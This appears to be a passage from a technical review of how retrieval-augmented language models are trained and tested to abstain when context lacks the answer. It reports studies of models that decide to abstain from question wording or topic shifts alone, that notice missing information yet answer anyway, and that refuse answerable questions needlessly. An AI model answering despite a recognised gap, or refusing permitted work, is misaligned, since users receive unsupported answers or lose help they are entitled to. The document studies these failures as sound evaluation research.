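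The easiest way to make an unanswerable example is to pair an ordinary question with a random passage. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested what a model learns from such examples. They fine-tuned T5-XL, an older language model, to give the answer when the passage contained it and to output "unanswerable" when the passage was random.

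They then had ChatGPT write harder passages for the test. When the question is who plays King Joffrey, one passage praises the actor's performance without naming him. Another describes Jack Gleeson, the correct answer, walking home through Dublin, but doesn't mention the role. The table shows how often the model abstained.

| Unanswerable training examples | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer |
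|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The first model had learned to detect a change of subject, so it almost never abstained when the passage was on topic. Li and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they trained a model on distractors from other questions. Adding SQuAD 2.0 fixed the problem here, probably because people wrote its unanswerable questions about the paragraphs they are paired with.

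The near-perfect rates in the second row do not predict how well the model would abstain on a real archive, because a vague paragraph of one or two sentences is easier to recognise as unhelpful than a contract with one clause missing. The rates also cover only unanswerable questions, so they do not show whether the second model still answered when it should.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only on answerable questions, then gave it passages that discussed both the question and the correct answer without connecting them. It answered correctly 70.7% of the time and abstained 0.4% of the time, so its loose soundness would be about 71% and its strict soundness close to zero. When the researchers replaced the correct name with a wrong one of the same type, the model still picked the name in that position 60.2% of the time, so it probably got many of its correct answers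 by copying a prominent name.

A model may have learned to abstain only when the context is on a different subject from the question. To check for this, a tester can group the unanswerable test questions by how similar the retriever rates each question and its context, then report the abstention rate for each group. If the model has this fault, the rate will fall sharply as similarity rises. The most similar contexts matter most, because those are the ones a retriever returns.

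### Cues in the wording of the question

A model can also use the question alone to decide whether to abstain. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, found this in embodied question answering, where a robot or simulated agent answers questions about rooms it has seen. They collected 1,636 questions that the agent should decline, such as who put a vase on a table when the images show only the vase, and combined them with the same number of answerable questions from an existing benchmark.

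Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, seemed to work very well, but it worked just as well when the researchers randomised the images or left them out. In the table, "decision accuracy" is how often the model was right to answer or abstain.

| Method | Correct abstentions | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.9% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the images | 83.3% | 86.5% |
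| Fine-tuning, randomised images | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuning, text only | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 85.1% | 85.9% |

The last method weighs only the words in the question, yet it matched the fine-tuned model. Wu and colleagues found that words such as "who" and "design" drove the decision to abstain, and that the fine-tuned model gave the same answer when a question was asked in different rooms. A likely cause is that the answerable and unanswerable questions differ in vocabulary because different people wrote them.

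In this benchmark, the agent can correctly decline some questions without looking at the scene. One category asks about matters of taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful, and the agent should decline these whatever the room looks like. But a question about the material of a teddy bear on the bed is unanswerable only if there is no teddy bear there. Most questions about documents are like the teddy bear question, because the same question about a deadline can be answered from one set of clauses but not from another.

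The remedy is to pair each question with a sufficient and an insufficient context, in both training and testing. The tester then counts the pairs in which the model answers correctly from the first context and abstains on the second. A model that uses only the question either answers both times or abstains both times, so it passes no pairs. If it abstains on half of the questions, its strict soundness is still 50%, which might look like partial success. A model that abstained at random half the time would pass at most 25% of the pairs.

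A developer can also look for these cues before training by fitting a simple word-based classifier to predict the label from the question alone. In a fully paired training set, each question appears once with each label, so the classifier cannot do better than 50%. Fitting a second classifier to the contexts alone shows whether their length or a visible gap predicts the label.

### Training that barely works

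Joren and colleagues tried to teach abstention with examples whose target was "I don't know". To choose them, they used an automatic classifier, which they call a rater, to identify insufficient contexts. The rater is Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to break the question into smaller ones, answer each from the context, and then decide whether the context is enough. It doesn't need a reference answer, so it can also work on live questions. The rater was right on 93% of their labelled cases, compared with 81% for searching the context for the reference answer.

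They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from either Musique or HotpotQA. In one version, they kept all the reference answers. In another, they changed the target to "I don't know" for 400 questions whose context was insufficient to answer them. They also tried changing the target for 400 random questions, with similar results.

| | Musique, correct | Musique, abstained | Musique, wrong | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, abstained | HotpotQA, wrong |
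|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Reference answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| With "I don't know" examples | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Training on reference answers eliminated abstention entirely, which shows that fine-tuning can erode it. Training with "I don't know" examples restored very little of it. The resulting model still abstained less than the original on both benchmarks and gave more wrong answers. The paper's introduction states that fine-tuning can raise the abstention rate, but this is true only compared with the model trained on reference answers.

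Two details of the set-up may explain much of the failure, though the researchers tested neither explanation. First, the labels contradicted each other. According to the rater, about 56% of the HotpotQA questions the researchers sampled from had insufficient contexts, or roughly 1,120 out of 2,000. Only 400 of these had "I don't know" as the target, so the training still rewarded an answer for the other 720 or so. Second, the results varied widely during training, and the researchers kept the saved version with the most correct answers, which favours models that guess.

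A developer can avoid both problems by giving every insufficient context the same target and choosing between saved versions on both completeness and soundness. The comparison should also include the model before fine-tuning, because without that first row of the table, a rise in abstention from 0% to 2% would look like progress.

Later methods, including those of Li and colleagues and of Sato and colleagues, were more successful. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on questions that lack a condition, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. They used supervised examples first, then reinforcement learning.

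| Training | Correct, answerable questions | Refused, answerable questions | Refused, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Without unanswerable examples | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Supervised examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The original model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals were worse than random. Full training reversed this, but the model still attempted almost a third of the unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues write that full training preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true relative to the original model, but performance is about ten percentage points lower than when the same training leaves out unanswerable examples.

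Their reward also encourages the model to abstain for the right reason. Saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question earns 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. After training, 80.9% of the refusals on unanswerable questions came with a correct explanation. A tester can apply the same standard to the contract case, where "the contract sets no deadline" is a better sign than "Reject" alone that the model abstained for the right reason.

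### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that writes out its reasoning may recognise that information is missing and still give an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues observed this in two reasoning models. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often it happens, using a judge model to decide whether the reasoning had identified the missing information. Most of their training problems were mathematical, with a necessary condition removed, and the tests added questions on history, science and medical diagnosis.

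They compared three versions of each model. Plain reinforcement learning rewarded the right final behaviour. Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to write down whether a question can be answered before trying to solve it, and to stop if it judges that it can't be answered. The table groups the underspecified questions by what the model did.

| Model and training | Gap not noticed | Noticed, but answered | Abstained |
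|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Both original models answered more than half of the questions on which they had noticed the gap. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated this error, which is partly a result of its format, because a model that has to stop after writing "unanswerable" has little opportunity to go on and answer. In Qwen, nearly all the remaining errors were gaps that the model never noticed. (The paper gives two figures for how often Qwen noticed the gap after plain reinforcement learning. The table uses 69.4%. With the other, 77.8%, it would have noticed but answered 14.2%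 of the questions.)

The method also made both models refuse some answerable questions, though they had attempted all of them before. DeepSeek's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, and Qwen's fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. Without any training, an instruction to check for missing information first produced about as much abstention as plain reinforcement learning, so a developer should try the instruction before paying for a training run.

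These problems are mostly not retrieval failures, and the proportions may differ for documents, but the distinction is useful because the two errors need different remedies. If the model fails to detect that the contract sets no deadline, it needs more training examples in which a relevant clause is missing. If it writes that the deadline is missing but applies the written-form clause anyway, its answer doesn't follow from its reasoning, and that step is the problem. A tester can distinguish the two errors by reading the reasoning behind a sample of wrong answers on stripped contexts. Where a service hides the reasoning, the tester can ask the model to judge whether the context is sufficient before it answers.

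### Abstaining too often

Every method of encouraging abstention can also produce needless refusals. Wu and colleagues added a general instruction about abstaining to the prompt of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and correct abstentions rose from 29% to 76%. Judging by their precision figures, needless refusals also rose, from about 9% to 58%. Decision accuracy barely changed, going from 60% to 59%, so the model abstained more often but was no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Another system, given a more detailed instruction, refused almost every question.

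In reinforcement learning, the balance between answering and refusing depends on how heavily needless refusals are penalized. Liang and colleagues tested penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 point. The model refused 36.2% of the answerable questions with no penalty, 22.8% with the 0.5-point penalty and 20.4% with the 1-point penalty. Correct refusals also fell, from 82.4% with no penalty to 68.1% with the 1-point penalty.

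Penalizing needless refusals means a model must be more confident that the evidence is missing before refusing scores higher than answering. Suppose the model assigns probability *v* to the evidence being missing, and would answer correctly if it were present. A correct answer or a correct refusal earns 1 point, and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering then earns 1 − *v* on average. If a needless refusal earns 0, refusing earns *v* on average, which is higher when *v* is above one half. If a needless refusal loses 1 point, refusing earns *v* − (1 − *v*), which is higher only when *v* is above two thirds.

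This reward encourages a model to guess when it cannot work out the answer to an answerable question, because a wrong answer earns 0 and a refusal earns −1. Gu and colleagues use the same scores. But when the ten-day clause is in the context, the buyer would much rather get a refusal than a misreading. A developer can correct the reward by making the penalty for a wrong answer at least as large as the penalty for a needless refusal.

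### What a wrong answer has to cost

How cautious a model should be depends on how often the evidence is missing and how much harm a wrong answer does. For example, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues found that on HotpotQA, Merlin-Arthur training lowered completeness from 98% to 90% and raised soundness from 26% to 90% compared with standard fine-tuning.

Suppose 20 of 100 questions lack evidence. The cautious model avoids 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 wrong answers, and it loses 80 × 0.08 = 6.4 correct ones. If losing a correct answer costs 1 unit, the two models are equally good when a wrong answer costs 6.4/12.8 = 0.5 units. In general, with *u* as the share of questions that lack evidence, the break-even cost is

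(1 − *u*) × loss of completeness / (*u* × gain in soundness)

| Questions lacking evidence, out of 100 | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 32.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

If the retriever fails on a fifth of the questions, the cautious model is better when a wrong answer does at least a little more than half as much harm as a needless refusal. If the retriever fails on 5%, a wrong answer has to do about 2.4 times as much harm for the cautious model to be better. It probably does in the contract example, where a needless refusal means that somebody has to look up the clause, while a wrong "in time" could decide a dispute. For a tool that suggests further reading, the less cautious model may be the better choice.

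Developers should not apply the figures in the table directly to a real system, because the rates come from stripped contexts, not natural retrieval misses. Conditional evaluation also leaves out the questions that each model got wrong. Developers need rates for questions where their system's own retriever succeeded or failed.

The calculation also assumes that every lost answer becomes a refusal. Completeness alone does not show this, because a wrong answer lowers it as much as a refusal does. With 5 unsupported questions, the cautious model would give more wrong answers in total than the other model if more than 42% of the 7.6 lost answers became wrong answers. The tester should therefore count wrong answers and refusals separately.

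Loose soundness is the right measure for this purpose. Under the strict definition, some of the gain could come from the model abstaining on questions it used to answer correctly from memory, which doesn't prevent any wrong answers.

A small value of *u* is hard to measure with an automatic rater. Suppose the rater misjudges 7% of sufficient contexts and 7% of insufficient ones. If 5% of contexts are actually insufficient, it will flag about 11% as insufficient, and most of those flags will be wrong. Using 11% for *u* would put the break-even cost at about 1 instead of 2.4 and make caution look more worthwhile than it is. A developer can correct for this by measuring the rater's error rates on hand-labelled contexts from the archive.

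### Adjusting caution after training

Parcalabescu calls the choice of loss weights in Merlin-Arthur training "a product decision", but changing them requires another training run. A threshold outside the model is easier to adjust.

Joren and colleagues built an abstention rule from two signals: the model's confidence in its own answer and a smaller model's rating of whether the context is sufficient. A simple statistical model combines them to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong, and the system abstains when that risk is above a chosen limit. On HotpotQA, at the strictest limits, the answers Gemma 27B gave were over 10% more accurate with both signals than with confidence alone. On Musique, adding the rating made no difference for Gemma 27B.

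The method needs two changes for a private archive. It predicts wrong answers, so a confident answer from memory can pass. The developer should train it to predict unsupported answers instead. The smaller rater also needs to change because it processes the context in blocks of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole context if any block is sufficient. It can miss an answer that depends on clauses in different blocks.

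### Checks before deployment

Some of these checks are worth repeating after release, because a new retriever, model or prompt can change both error rates. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of commercial systems with planted questions that the document collection could not answer. In one group of 54 trials, Gemini answered 53, OpenAI's system 12 and CustomGPT.ai 9. The paper also reports that 11% of CustomGPT.ai's abstentions cited sources, and describes this as a sign of too much caution. The system may have cited a source only to explain what that source lacks, but abstentions with citations are a good place to start looking for needless ones.

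1. Fit a simple classifier to the training questions alone and another to the contexts alone. If either can predict when to abstain, rebuild the examples.
2. Collect real retrieval misses from the archive, including cases where only part of the evidence is missing, and have someone who knows the documents confirm the labels.
3. Test each question with and without its evidence, and count the pairs in which the model both answers correctly and abstains correctly.
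4. Run the original model on the same pairs with the final prompt, to see what the training added.
5. Read a sample of wrong answers to see whether the model noticed the gap, and a sample of abstentions to see whether it named the right one.
6. Count needless refusals and misreadings separately when the evidence is present.
7. Estimate how often the retriever misses the evidence, agree with the users on what a wrong answer costs, and calculate whether the added caution is worth it.
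8. Keep a set of planted unanswerable questions, and run it again whenever the model, prompt or retriever changes.
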